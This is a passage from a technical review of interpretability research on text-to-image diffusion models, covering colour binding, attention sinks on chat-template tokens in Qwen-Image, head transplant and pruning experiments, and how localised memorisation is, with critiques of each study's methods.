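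### Tracing a colour through FLUX

Mazur and colleagues used their transcoder graphs to trace colours through FLUX.1-schnell and found that the text matters mostly at the start. Over the model's four steps, the share of attribution from text-side sources fell from 89.9 to 5.4 percent, averaged over 20 image features. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat in 72.2 percent of images when applied in the first two steps, and in none when applied in the last two.

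In their colour experiments, Mazur and colleagues study what they call colour priors. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one. In layer 10, they found an image feature that is active on red regions of any object. In the graph for the white stop sign, features on the words "stop sign" increase this red feature's activation, features for "white" decrease it, and the increase is larger. So a wrong colour can come from the object's own word, without leaking from another object.

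They tested the graph by multiplying the activations of selected features by −80 and regenerating the image. To check whether the graph added anything, they always modified the red feature plus three others and varied only how they chose the three. The table covers eight prompts with 30 images each, labelled by one annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image.

| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
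|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone, no extra features | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. It more clearly reduces how often the object is destroyed. However, it destroyed all 30 strawberries on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", which suggests that the colour and object features can't be separated for some objects.

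Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that a graph with frozen attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, which limits what it can explain about binding. Suppose a prompt for a red apple and a blue cup yields a red cup. A graph for the red feature at one of the cup's patches could show that the red came from the word "red" through the value-output parts of the heads in certain layers. But it wouldn't explain why the cup's patches attended to "red", and that attention may be the whole error. Explaining the attention pattern would also require splitting the attention scores into contributions from the query and key sides.

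The graphs are also limited for studying binding because by default they add up each feature's contributions over all positions, and binding depends on position. They do keep a map of where each feature is active. On average, identified features account for only 46 percent of what drives an image feature, while transcoder errors and unexpanded parts of the graph account for another 30 percent. The graphs hold attention fixed, but in the interventions the model recomputes attention when it generates the changed image, so a successful intervention may work partly through attention shifts that its graph leaves out.

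### The text encoder or the attention

Binding errors appear in the text vectors in some of these results and in the attention pattern in others. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest comparison because it tests the same seven methods, including no intervention, on two very different models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net with a CLIP text encoder, and Sana 0.6B, a diffusion transformer with a Gemma 2 text encoder.

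Their own method uses a grammar parser to work out which word modifies which. It then rewrites the prompt, for example by putting "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." in front of the original. It also adjusts the noisy image at each step so that the attention maps meet certain conditions, such as "blue" and "banana" covering the same patches.

The main evidence for the encoder's role comes from removing these components one at a time. On colour prompts, dropping the rewritten prefix lowered Sana's score by 0.065 points and Stable Diffusion's by 0.021. Dropping the condition that keeps the two objects' attention on separate sides lowered Stable Diffusion's score by 0.030 and made no significant difference to Sana's. Yamaki and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text vectors, because Gemma's can carry an explicit instruction about which colour goes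 where, while CLIP's carry little of it, so Stable Diffusion needs help in the attention.

Ambiguous sentences show the same difference more strongly. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. For each reading, the method rewrites the sentence so that only that reading is possible. Without the rewriting, the share of images that matched the intended reading fell by 18.0 points on Sana and by 4.1 points on Stable Diffusion, where the drop was not significant.

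Structured guidance also did badly in this comparison, lowering the colour score from 0.379 to 0.359 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.680 to 0.476 for Sana. Gemma's vectors may hold useful information about which colour belongs to which object, which encoding the phrases separately loses. In that case, mixing context into the tokens would harm binding in CLIP but help it in Gemma. But Yamaki and colleagues had to adapt the method to Sana themselves, and Sana may instead have done worse because vectors assembled from separate encodings were unlike those it saw in training.

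The evidence for attention's role in binding comes from methods that leave the text vectors unchanged. SynGen, which makes the attention maps of a modifier and its noun more similar, raised the colour score from 0.379 to 0.715 on Stable Diffusion and from 0.680 to 0.802 on Sana. So the heads can write the right colours once the patches attend to the right words. This doesn't prove that the text vectors encode which modifier belongs to which noun, because SynGen gets that pairing from a parser.

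For position, attention looks more important in both models. On prompts about left, right, top and bottom, the full method raised Stable Diffusion's score from 0.115 to 0.305 and Sana's from 0.314 to 0.453. Without the condition on where the two objects' attention is centred, the scores fall almost to their starting values, at about 0.128 and 0.331. A better encoder gives a higher starting score but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

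Comparing the two models can't settle how much the encoder contributes, since they also differ in architecture, size and training data. Wang and colleagues changed only the encoder, but on a toy task, and found that random word vectors with position codes worked about as well as T5. The heads need a usable signal of which words belong together, and CLIP seems to supply a poor one. For colour, I expect that a better encoder would remove many errors in CLIP-based models, and that attention accounts for more of the remaining errors in newer models.

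### How often models still fail

The table collects scores from the two 2026 studies that report them for unmodified models. An automatic evaluator scored each image from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average scores, not the share of correct images. The studies used different settings, so small differences between models from different studies mean little.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position (left, right, top, bottom) |
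|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 0.115 |
| Sana 0.6B | 0.680 | 0.525 | 0.641 | 0.314 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.792 | 0.500 | 0.642 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.796 | 0.582 | 0.731 | not reported |
| Sana 0.6B with CCG Diffusion | 0.807 | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.453 |

Colour has improved most since Stable Diffusion 1.4, and position remains far behind it even with help. Models also still omit objects. FLUX.1-dev drew both objects in 81 percent of images for two-object prompts, the rate expected if each object appeared independently 90 percent of the time. At that rate, all six objects in a longer prompt would appear in about 53 percent of images, but FLUX drew all six in 18 percent. Objects in a crowded prompt therefore evidently interfere with one another.

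These models all date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores don't show how often the strongest generators of 2026 put a colour or an object in the wrong place. There is less evidence for newer models. Z-Image's GenEval score combines colour and position with other prompt types, so it doesn't give a rate for either error. *CAST* collected incorrect images from FLUX.2-dev, which show that the model still makes compositional mistakes, but the prompts were chosen for their difficulty.

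## Models in which text and image tokens share one attention operation

Most of the evidence so far is consistent with image tokens taking content from the prompt words at layer after layer. Li, Li and colleagues challenged this view in July 2026 with experiments on Qwen-Image, which has 60 joint-attention layers of 24 heads. They concluded that the image tokens take information about the object from the prompt words in the first layer and afterwards rely mainly on a few formatting tokens. They have good evidence that the formatting tokens matter, but weaker evidence for how information about the object reaches those tokens, and one experiment in their appendix is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

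### Chat-template tokens

Qwen-Image's text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a chat language model that also accepts images. Its input follows a fixed chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so the encoder receives the prompt "An apple" inside a longer text. The text before the prompt consists of a system message, which asks for a description of the image's colours, shapes, sizes and other details, and a marker that opens the user's turn. The text after the prompt consists of a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

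After the encoder runs, Qwen-Image discards everything before the prompt. It keeps the prompt tokens and the five tokens after them, which Li and colleagues call template tokens. The text of these five tokens is the same for every prompt.

### How much attention the template tokens get

For "An apple", the five template tokens received 23 percent of the image tokens' attention, averaged over layers, heads and denoising steps. The two prompt tokens received 2 percent, and other image tokens received the rest. Across GenEval's prompts, the template tokens received 76 percent of the image tokens' attention to text. The marker that closes the user's turn was the most-attended text token in 54 percent of combinations of step, layer and head.

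Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on two sets of longer prompts. DPG-Bench has dense English descriptions, and Qwen-Image-Bench has Chinese prompts.

| Prompts | Average length in tokens | Template tokens' share of image-to-text attention | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
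| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The last column shows that the template tokens are attention sinks regardless of the prompt's length or language. But the 76 percent figure depends on the prompts being short. On DPG-Bench, the prompt words together get 71 percent of the attention to text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that image tokens have mostly stopped attending to them. The experiments below all use short prompts.

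Attention to the sink is near zero in the first layer, reaches half its later level only at layer 11, and peaks around layer 20. Li and colleagues argue that the sink must therefore form during the model's computation, because unusually large input vectors would attract attention from the first layer on.

### What the template tokens contain at the start

The template tokens follow the prompt, so the encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in them. To check, Li and colleagues encoded two prompts and generated an image from the words of one and the template tokens of the other. The image showed the object that the words named, with only minor changes in details that the prompt didn't specify.

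They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted this average for the real tokens in 40 other prompts. They used DINOv3, a pretrained image model, to compare the images generated with the real and averaged tokens. The median similarity was 0.99, but a few images changed drastically and lowered the mean to 0.93. In these, the object sometimes disappeared or changed in number, and the worst cases became a portrait of a person. Qwen-Image also generates a portrait when the prompt is empty, so Li and colleagues interpret the failures as a fallback to a default when the prompt's signal is too weak. Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly removed these failures.

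The template tokens therefore start with a little information about the prompt, but usually too little to matter. If they later hold the object's identity, most of that information must have entered them during generation.

### Turning an apple into a banana

For the next tests, Li and colleagues ran a single denoising step of a Qwen-Image version that others had distilled to work in two. They generated one image from "An apple" and another from "A banana". Then they repeated the apple run with the queries, keys and values of some heads copied from the banana run, and increased the number of copied heads until the object changed.

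The order of copying made a large difference. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt words, the apple became a banana after about 18 percent of the 1,440 heads. When they started with the heads that attend most, the banana did not appear, and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. Other pairs of prompts gave the same result. They conclude that the heads that attend most to the prompt are not the ones that carry the information about the object.

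This experiment can't separate the two parts of a head, because copying queries, keys and values together copies the head's whole output. Separating them would require one run that copies only the queries and keys and another that copies only the values.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the template tokens. Some heads that attend little to the prompt words attend strongly to the template tokens, but others attend almost only to other image tokens. In the banana run, the image tokens soon contain information about a banana, so any head that moves information between image tokens can bring it into the apple run. Ranking heads by their attention to the template tokens, highest first, would have been a more direct test.

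Replacing the outputs of the heads that read the prompt made the image drift from an apple towards a portrait, so these heads affect the image in this model.

### How the object reaches the template tokens

To trace the route, Li and colleagues blocked the template tokens from attending to one group of tokens, first in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on. Blocking attention to the prompt words left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image tokens had little effect in layer 1 alone, but the apple was lost when layer 2 was blocked as well.

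They explain this as a transfer in two stages. In layer 1, the image tokens get information about the object from the prompt words. The template tokens can't get it from the image tokens in that layer, because the image tokens are pure noise when they enter it. In layer 2, the template tokens get it from the image tokens, and image tokens in later layers can then get it from the template tokens.

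The test supports the second stage better than the first. It shows that in layer 2 the template tokens depend on the image tokens but hardly on the prompt words. It doesn't show that the image tokens stop depending on the prompt words after layer 1, because the masks didn't change what the image tokens attend to. Blocking image tokens from attending to the prompt words in every layer after the first would test that directly. If the apple still appeared, the claim would be much stronger.

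The second stage also has another explanation. The block acts before the softmax, so the template tokens attend more to text and may end up with abnormal vectors. These vectors could spoil the picture even if the tokens had never held the object's identity.

An experiment in the appendix raises a bigger problem. Li and colleagues again copied queries, keys and values from the banana run, this time for one group of tokens in all heads, over more and more layers.

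| Tokens whose queries, keys and values they copied | Result in the apple run |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | Drastic change after a fraction of the layers, but no banana |
| Prompt tokens | Almost no change until nearly all layers, and no banana |

If the object entered the image through the prompt words in layer 1, copying the banana's prompt tokens in that layer should have put a banana into the image tokens, but the picture remained an apple. Later layers may still get "apple" from the prompt tokens, whose vectors in the residual stream remain mostly those of the apple run. This would conflict with the claim that the transfer ends in layer 1. Alternatively, the template tokens may contain enough of "apple" from the start to produce one in this one-step model, which would conflict with the claim that they start almost empty. Generating one-step images from the words of one prompt and the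 template tokens of the other would help distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity. This is a more modest claim than their title makes, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. They use "register" to mean a token that the model uses for storage although its own text means little. The results support a weaker version of the title's claim, in which the template tokens help maintain the object but can't specify it on their own.

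### Kinds of heads and stages of depth

Li and colleagues divide the heads into two groups, though they note that some heads belong to both. Identity-carrying heads determine which object appears and keep it in place. Rendering heads attend almost entirely from image tokens to other image tokens and make the patches fit together. Silencing even a small fraction of the rendering heads broke the picture into unrelated patches.

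The boundary between the groups is uncertain because the heads in the transplant were ranked only by how little they attend to the prompt words. Some of the heads that turned the apple into a banana may be rendering heads that brought over a banana's shape and colours from the other run's image tokens.

To study depth, they took the roughly 270 heads at the start of the successful order and copied them in three groups.

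| Layers | Heads copied | Share of all heads in those layers | Effect of copying only this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 89 | 37% | Object changes cleanly, in both directions |
| 11 to 50 | 96 | 10% | Almost no change |
| 51 to 60 | 85 | 35% | Object changes, with some distortion |

From this they infer that early layers determine the object, middle layers maintain it, and late layers refine it. The groups contain similar numbers of heads, so head count doesn't explain the difference. But the middle heads make up only a tenth of the heads in their layers, and the rest were still computing an apple. Copying the same share of heads in each group of layers would be a fairer comparison.

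The commit stage also fits poorly with the idea that template tokens are the main store of the object's identity. The heads that switch the object most cleanly are in the first ten layers, where image tokens don't yet attend strongly to the template tokens. At that depth, the object's identity is probably stored mainly in the image tokens.

### Pruning the heads that read the prompt

If the heads that attend most to the prompt words matter little, it should be possible to remove them to save computation. Li and colleagues ranked all heads by their average attention to the prompt words and removed the top-ranked ones during the last 80 percent of the denoising steps. They kept all heads for the first 20 percent because those steps determine the object and are more sensitive. For comparison, they also separately removed the heads that attend most to the template tokens and a random selection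 of heads. The table gives the scores on GenEval and on HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 216 strongest prompt-readers | 75.8 | 9.47 |
| 288 strongest prompt-readers | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 strongest template-readers | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 random heads | 51.3 | 4.86 |
| 360 strongest prompt-readers | 74.7 | 8.76 |
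| 400 strongest prompt-readers | 74.0 | 8.44 |

Removing 360 heads, a quarter of the total, for 80 percent of the steps cuts the computation in joint attention by 20 percent and lowers the GenEval score by 1.4 points. It also changes the images, which have an LPIPS distance of 0.39 from the originals, and noticeably lowers the preference score, so Li and colleagues recommend removing 216 heads instead.

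The comparison between the two groups of text-readers is the best evidence in the study that the template tokens are useful. Both groups have 288 heads, but removing the template-readers lowers the score by 6.5 points, while removing the prompt-readers lowers it by only 0.6. The random control is less informative than it looks, because a random fifth of all heads includes about a fifth of the rendering heads, and removing only a few of those ruins the image. Random heads with the same amount of image-to-image attention as the prompt-readers would make a better control.

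The test covers only the later steps and GenEval's short prompts, although on longer prompts most of the attention to text goes to the prompt words. Li and colleagues also give only a total score, which could hide damage to binding. One of GenEval's six kinds of prompt tests position, and another tests the colours of two objects. If the six count about equally, an 8-point loss on position alone would lower the total by about 1.4 points.

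### Other joint-attention models

Li and colleagues measured the same attention shares on GenEval in two other models. FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter model, uses a Mistral language model as its encoder and keeps the whole chat template, including the system message. Its 33 template tokens receive 92 percent of the image tokens' attention to text, and the word "that" in the system message is most often the top token. Krea-2-Turbo, a smaller model, uses Qwen3-VL as its encoder and the same template as Qwen-Image. Its template tokens receive 67 percent of this attention, and the final line break is the strongest sink.

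In FLUX.2, the system message comes before the prompt. A language model like Mistral computes each token's vector using only the tokens up to that point, so the vector for the template token "that" is the same for every prompt when it enters the diffusion transformer. Any information it later holds about an apple must have been added inside the diffusion transformer.

Sample images in the appendix show similar results from the head transplant in both models. Li and colleagues don't report layer masking or pruning for either model, so the evidence for the route through the image tokens, and for the model's ability to do without prompt-readers, comes only from Qwen-Image. Attention sinks appear more widely. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues found them among the text tokens of FLUX.1 and Z-Image.

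In older joint-attention models, the prompt words seem to matter more. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined the padding tokens that extend a short prompt to a fixed length. Before every attention layer in FLUX.1, the researchers replaced either the padding tokens or the prompt tokens with tokens from a prompt made only of padding, then measured CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt.

| Text tokens left in place | Similarity to the prompt |
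|---|---|
| All | 0.33 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.33 |
| Padding tokens only | 0.22 |
| None | 0.10 |

The padding tokens pick up some information during generation, since keeping only them gives a better match to the prompt than keeping no tokens. For "two dogs writing poetry", they preserved some of the visual features but not the writing. However, the prompt tokens alone do as well as the full set, so FLUX.1 doesn't need the padding to follow the prompt, at least as measured by CLIP. The difference from Qwen-Image may come from the encoder, the architecture or the tests, and running the same replacement in Qwen-Image would narrow down the cause.

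Two other studies suggest that later layers still use the text. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) finds that text tokens lose information with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In deeper layers, small classifiers became steadily worse at telling from a token's vector whether the token was, for example, a noun, an adjective or a spatial relation, and information about spatial relations was lost fastest. Adding the text vectors of an early layer back into all later layers raised the GenEval position score from 0.195 to 0.253 in FLUX.1 and from 0.755 to 0.803 in Qwen-Image. The total score also rose in both models.

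In Stable Diffusion 3, adding the early text vectors only in the second half of the layers still raised the total from 0.679 to 0.692, which suggests that image tokens use the text after the first layer. But the method refreshes all the text tokens together, so in Qwen-Image the benefit may have come through the template tokens and not the prompt words. That would fit the account of Li and colleagues. Refreshing each group separately would show which one produced the benefit.

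*TexTailor* (2026) likewise reports that, in joint-attention models, removing certain layers does less damage than removing the text from those layers. It also finds that meaning appears in earlier layers and fine detail in later ones, the same order as in Qwen-Image.

### What remains of the two-part account

Every head in a joint-attention model still splits exactly into a query-key part and a value-output part. But the text tokens change from layer to layer, so a token's word no longer indicates what a head takes from it. In Qwen-Image, a head that attends to the word "assistant" may write information about an apple, and it isn't possible to tell this from the head's matrices alone.

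The text tokens are still unchanged in the first layer. According to Li and colleagues, this is where the prompt enters the image. The layer has only 24 heads, so a researcher could compute each head's output for "apple" and for "banana", then remove the heads whose outputs differ most. If the image still showed the object, the prompt would have to enter in later layers as well.

Little of this evidence concerns binding. "An apple" has one object and no attribute to misplace, so the transplants and masks can't show how a patch gets the right colour when the prompt names two colours. The formula for a head implies that if the patches for both objects in "a red square above a blue circle" attend mostly to the same closing marker, a single head can't write red into one and blue into the other. The patches would have to attend to different tokens, use different heads, or already hold their own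 colours and keep them through image-to-image attention.

A transplant could help show which tokens carry the pairing of colours and shapes. One would generate an image from "a red square above a blue circle", but copy in only the template tokens' keys and values from a run on "a blue square above a red circle". If the colours changed places, the template tokens would carry the pairing. If they did not, the pairing would have to come from the prompt words or the image tokens.

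## Where scores for single heads mislead

In Qwen-Image, the heads that attend most to the prompt words are among those whose removal does the least damage. Most shortlists of heads start from attention weights, so it matters when a score for a single head is reliable. Some failures of these scores call for analyzing something smaller than a head, such as one direction in its value-output matrix, and others call for something larger, such as a whole layer.

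### Attention received is not influence

Wu and Summa asked whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs the tokens that its heads attend to most. For each head and denoising step, they averaged the attention each token received and called the token with the highest average the sink. On average, the sink received 1.9 percent of a head's attention in layer 6, 9.5 percent in layer 12 and 5.1 percent in layer 18. If attention were spread evenly over the more than 4,000 tokens, each would receive about 0.02 percent. All but one of the 48,000 sinks they recorded were text tokens.

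They then blocked the sinks before the softmax and generated images for GenEval's 553 prompts from the same starting noise. HPS-v2 in the table is a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Tokens blocked in each head | Change in CLIP similarity | Change in HPS-v2 | Difference from the original image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
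| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

The pictures change visibly, but the match to the prompt doesn't get worse. Wu and Summa's best-known figure is that blocking sinks shifts the picture about six times as much as blocking random tokens. It comes from a separate, harsher test on 64 prompts, in which they blocked the same token in every head of layer 12. With five tokens, the factor falls to about four (0.436 against 0.104). The random tokens matched the sinks in number but not in the attention they received, so some gap is expected. A stricter control would block random groups of tokens that together receive as much attention as the sink.

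A token can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute little, because its contribution is its attention weight times its output vector. Suppose a patch gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and the sink's output vector has length 0.1, while a colour word has a weight of 0.05 and an output vector of length 4. The sink then contributes 0.08 and the colour word 0.20. Blocking the sink before the softmax multiplies every other weight by five, which raises the colour word's contribution to 1.0. The picture may therefore change a great deal even though the sink contributed little.

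CLIP similarity may be too coarse to register the damage. Results from Li, Yang and colleagues on FLUX.1 give some support for this. They removed three frequent sinks throughout generation, two in or at the edge of the text and one at the bottom-left corner of the image. The GenEval score, which depends on whether the right objects appear, fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while the score on the longer prompts of DPG-Bench rose slightly, from 83.67 to 84.19. In Stable Diffusion 3, however, Wu and Summa also used a model that answers questions about images and found no effect specific to sinks (+0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to 0.0040). Removing sinks may therefore harm some models more than others.

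A head's attention weights may be misleading if its most-attended token stays the same when the prompt changes completely. The contribution score of Zarei and colleagues, which also counts the length of the vector that the token writes, gives a better ranking than the attention weight alone, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the head wrote.

### Two pruning experiments that seem to disagree

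Wu and Summa removed tokens from heads that otherwise kept working. Removing the heads themselves is a different test, and its results look contradictory.

Li, Yang and colleagues measure how concentrated a head is by the share of its attention that goes to its most-attended token. Only 3 to 5 percent of the heads in FLUX.1 and Z-Image are strongly concentrated. In FLUX.1 they are mainly in single-stream layers 39 to 47, while in Z-Image one early head, L2H25, stands out. Removing the 50 most concentrated heads hurt Z-Image more than removing 50 random ones. In Qwen-Image, however, Li, Li and colleagues found that removing heads that attend to the template tokens did far less damage than removing random heads.

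| | Z-Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| How they ranked sink heads | concentration on any single token | image tokens' attention to the template tokens |
| Heads removed | 50 | 288 of 1,440 |
| Denoising steps affected | all (no limit stated) | last 80 percent |
| GenEval loss, sink heads | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |
| GenEval loss, random heads | 2.2 points | 24.8 points |

The sink heads matter in both models, but removing random heads was nearly harmless in one experiment and did severe damage in the other. The number of heads removed probably explains much of this difference, because a random fifth of Qwen-Image's heads includes many of its rendering heads, while fifty random heads would include few. Damage can also grow faster than the number of heads removed. In Z-Image, removing 20, 50 and 100 concentrated heads lowered four scores by an average of 1.12, 2.36 and 5.84 percent.

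The choice of steps also makes Qwen-Image's sink heads look less important, because the experiment removed no heads during the first fifth of the steps, when the model determines which object to draw. Removing 50 heads from Qwen-Image at every step, ranked by concentration as in Z-Image, would separate these explanations.

The Z-Image result is also less certain than it appears from the GenEval scores. On DPG-Bench, removing random heads lowered the score slightly more than removing sink heads did (to 86.91 against 87.06, from a baseline of 87.41). Li, Yang and colleagues made three random draws but don't report how much the scores varied between them, so a difference of one GenEval point may not persist with more draws.

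Heads that attend to the prompt words are a different group from sink heads, and removing the prompt-word heads from Qwen-Image did little harm. Anyone who reports whether "text-reading heads" are important therefore has to say which text tokens they counted when ranking the heads.

### Behaviour with no head of its own

Stable Diffusion reliably draws the castle but rarely draws a coaster when given the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster". In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Hayeon Jeong and Jong-Seok Lee collected 300 such prompts and compared this failure with memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training image almost exactly.

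They measured dominance by asking a vision-language model five yes-or-no questions about each concept. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the dominant and the suppressed concept, the score is

$$\frac{C_1\,(5-C_2)}{25}\times 100 .$$

An image with an unmistakable castle and one weak hint of a coaster scores 80, about the average over the paper's prompts. Scores below 36 count as balanced.

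They then flattened the attention of each cross-attention head in the model, one at a time. They counted a prompt as fixed if flattening any single head removed the problem.

| Problem | Model | Prompts that some single head fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised image | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| One concept dominates | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| One concept dominates | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

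Jeong and Lee conclude that memorisation tends to be concentrated in a few heads and dominance is spread over many. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because each prompt has as many chances to be fixed as the model has heads. If each of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a 0.5 percent chance of changing the picture enough to count as a fix, 47 percent of prompts would be counted as fixed, about the rate for dominance. The two problems are also judged differently, memorisation by similarity to training images and dominance by the questions above.

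Their second experiment is more convincing. They flattened random pairs and triples of heads within each of the first six cross-attention layers and averaged the outcomes. Larger groups fixed more cases of memorised images. For dominance, larger groups mostly produced broken images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and most images in Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept the problem. The contrast remained when they intervened only in the early steps.

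Boosting attention to the suppressed word and weakening attention to the dominant one in the early steps didn't help much either, lowering the average dominance score only from 80.08 to 74.76. Jeong and Lee traced part of the cause to the training data. When they fine-tuned models to learn a new castle, mountain or arena, the new concept generally became more dominant if the training images were more uniform. Looking for a responsible head may therefore be the wrong approach.

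#### Is memorisation really local?

The evidence on memorisation has changed since *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced it to individual neurons in the value layers of cross-attention. Pruning those neurons stopped the copying with little effect on other images. The same five researchers and Antoni Kowalczuk later tested the method in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025). They searched for text vectors, not necessarily corresponding to any words, that would bring a memorised image back after pruning.

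In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original prompts reproduced 98 percent of the memorised images, counting an image if at least one of ten attempts copied it. Pruning reduced this to 20 percent, but the optimised vectors brought it back to 99 percent. The search for these vectors seldom produced images that the model had not memorised, so it wasn't simply forcing arbitrary pictures out of the model. For one memorised image, Kowalczuk and colleagues started the search from 100 random points. Every run recovered the image, and the successful vectors were widely scattered.

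These results are compatible with Jeong and Lee's if ablating a single head shows how one prompt leads to the image, not where the model stores the image. The same caution applies to colours and shapes. Even if removing a head stops one prompt from producing red, another wording may still produce it through other heads.

Changing all the model's weights worked better here. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned them against the optimised vectors, and after five passes the model could still reproduce only 2 percent of the memorised images. Image quality didn't suffer. However, changing every weight doesn't show how the model retrieves a memorised image, and the method needs a list of the memorised images beforehand.

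Some content does appear to depend on a small share of heads, even in a large model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 1,368 heads of FLUX.1-dev by their sensitivity to nudity and found that inhibiting the top 5 percent, about 68 heads, was enough to remove it. An analyst can test whether a behaviour depends on a small group of heads by removing heads in ranked order and plotting both the behaviour and the image quality. If the images break down before the behaviour disappears, the ranking has probably not found such a group.

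### Several concepts in one head

A head can be important for a concept without being devoted to it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a copper object no longer looked like copper after Park and colleagues weakened the 11 heads most relevant to Material. If each of the 34 concepts on their list needed 11 heads of its own, the model would need 374 heads, but it has only 128. Other concepts may need fewer, and the copper result concerns one image, but some heads evidently have to serve more than one concept.

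Perturbing a shared head has side effects. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) perturbed one head at a time in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev and used the result to guide generation. Some heads changed the image's lighting, structure or colour. The sample images show that a single head can alter the whole picture, but not how often this happens.

Side effects are easy to miss if the analyst scores only the target concept. A head chosen for "red" should also be tested on prompts that never mention red, with separate scores for shapes, materials and general quality. If changing the head lowers those scores too, it affects more than red.

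The natural remedy is to work with smaller parts of a head. Gentile and colleagues found a head in CLIP's image encoder that responds to letters, with separate singular directions for "C", "M" and "S". Removing the whole head to suppress one letter would damage its response to the others, but removing one direction might not. Singular directions can be computed directly from the weights. However, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* points out that they can match several concepts only if the directions for those concepts are nearly perpendicular, and those for related painters' styles probably aren't.

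Learned features avoid this restriction, since a model can have more features than dimensions and they can lie at any angle. But they require training an extra network for each layer, and that network makes errors. A single feature can also be too small a unit. Mazur and colleagues found that steering groups of features from their graphs changed images in ways that steering one feature could not, so one still has to decide which features belong together.

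### When other heads compensate

Removing a head may change nothing even if the full model uses it, because other heads can take over its role. In Li and Wang's small model, removing L1H2 lowered spatial accuracy by about 7 points with L0H0 present and 16 without it.

Pruning to remove memorised images shows the same problem on a larger scale. After pruning the neurons that NeMo had selected, Kowalczuk and colleagues found new text vectors that brought the images back, and NeMo selected different neurons for those vectors. Repeating the cycle did not make the model resistant to such vectors. The two pruning methods they studied, NeMo and Wanda, also selected different locations. NeMo selected no neurons in three of the seven layers it examined, while Wanda selected weights in all the layers it covers, which belong to the feed-forward networks.

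In a model with separate cross-attention, the text tokens never change, so a later cross-attention head can compensate for a removed head only by changing its attention weights. Comparing those weights before and after the removal shows which heads now attend more to the word the removed head attended to. Repeating the ablation with the weights fixed as they were before the removal prevents this kind of compensation. If the damage is then much larger, the other heads were making up for part of the loss. A small difference doesn't rule out compensation elsewhere, because self-attention and the feed-forward networks can still respond.

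Joint attention makes the test harder because the text tokens change too. Another head may then supply the missing content through its values, while its attention weights hardly change.

Removing larger units helps because a group can contain both a head and another head that can take over its role. Removing a whole layer removes any replacement within it, but not one in the next layer. It also removes everything else the layer does, so the damage is harder to interpret.

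### Changes with the step, the prompt and the score

A label such as "the head that reads the first shape word" suggests a permanent job, which the evidence from sinks only partly supports. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each head concentrated its attention, first with GenEval's short prompts and then with DPG-Bench's long ones. The two sets of measurements were highly correlated, at 0.988 in FLUX.1 and 0.983 in Z-Image. But the tokens that the heads concentrated on were much less stable. The share of heads whose top token varied widely between prompts rose from 6.8 percent on GenEval to 92.2 percent on DPG-Bench in FLUX.1, and from 2.7 to 49.4 percent in Z-Image.

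A head can reliably concentrate its attention on one token, even though that token varies with the prompt. A description based on one set of prompts may therefore be right that the head's attention is concentrated but wrong about which token it attends to. Testing the head on prompts that vary in length and in the position of the important words would reveal this error.

What a head attends to also changes during generation. In FLUX.1, the sets of five most-attended tokens overlapped by 55 percent between neighbouring steps but by only 30 percent across a whole stage of denoising. The share of image tokens among them rose from 41 percent in the early steps to 50 percent in the late ones. Averaging a head over all steps therefore gives a pattern that may not occur at any step. Wang and colleagues' relation head and shape head are most active at different steps, so averaging would also make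 them look less distinct.

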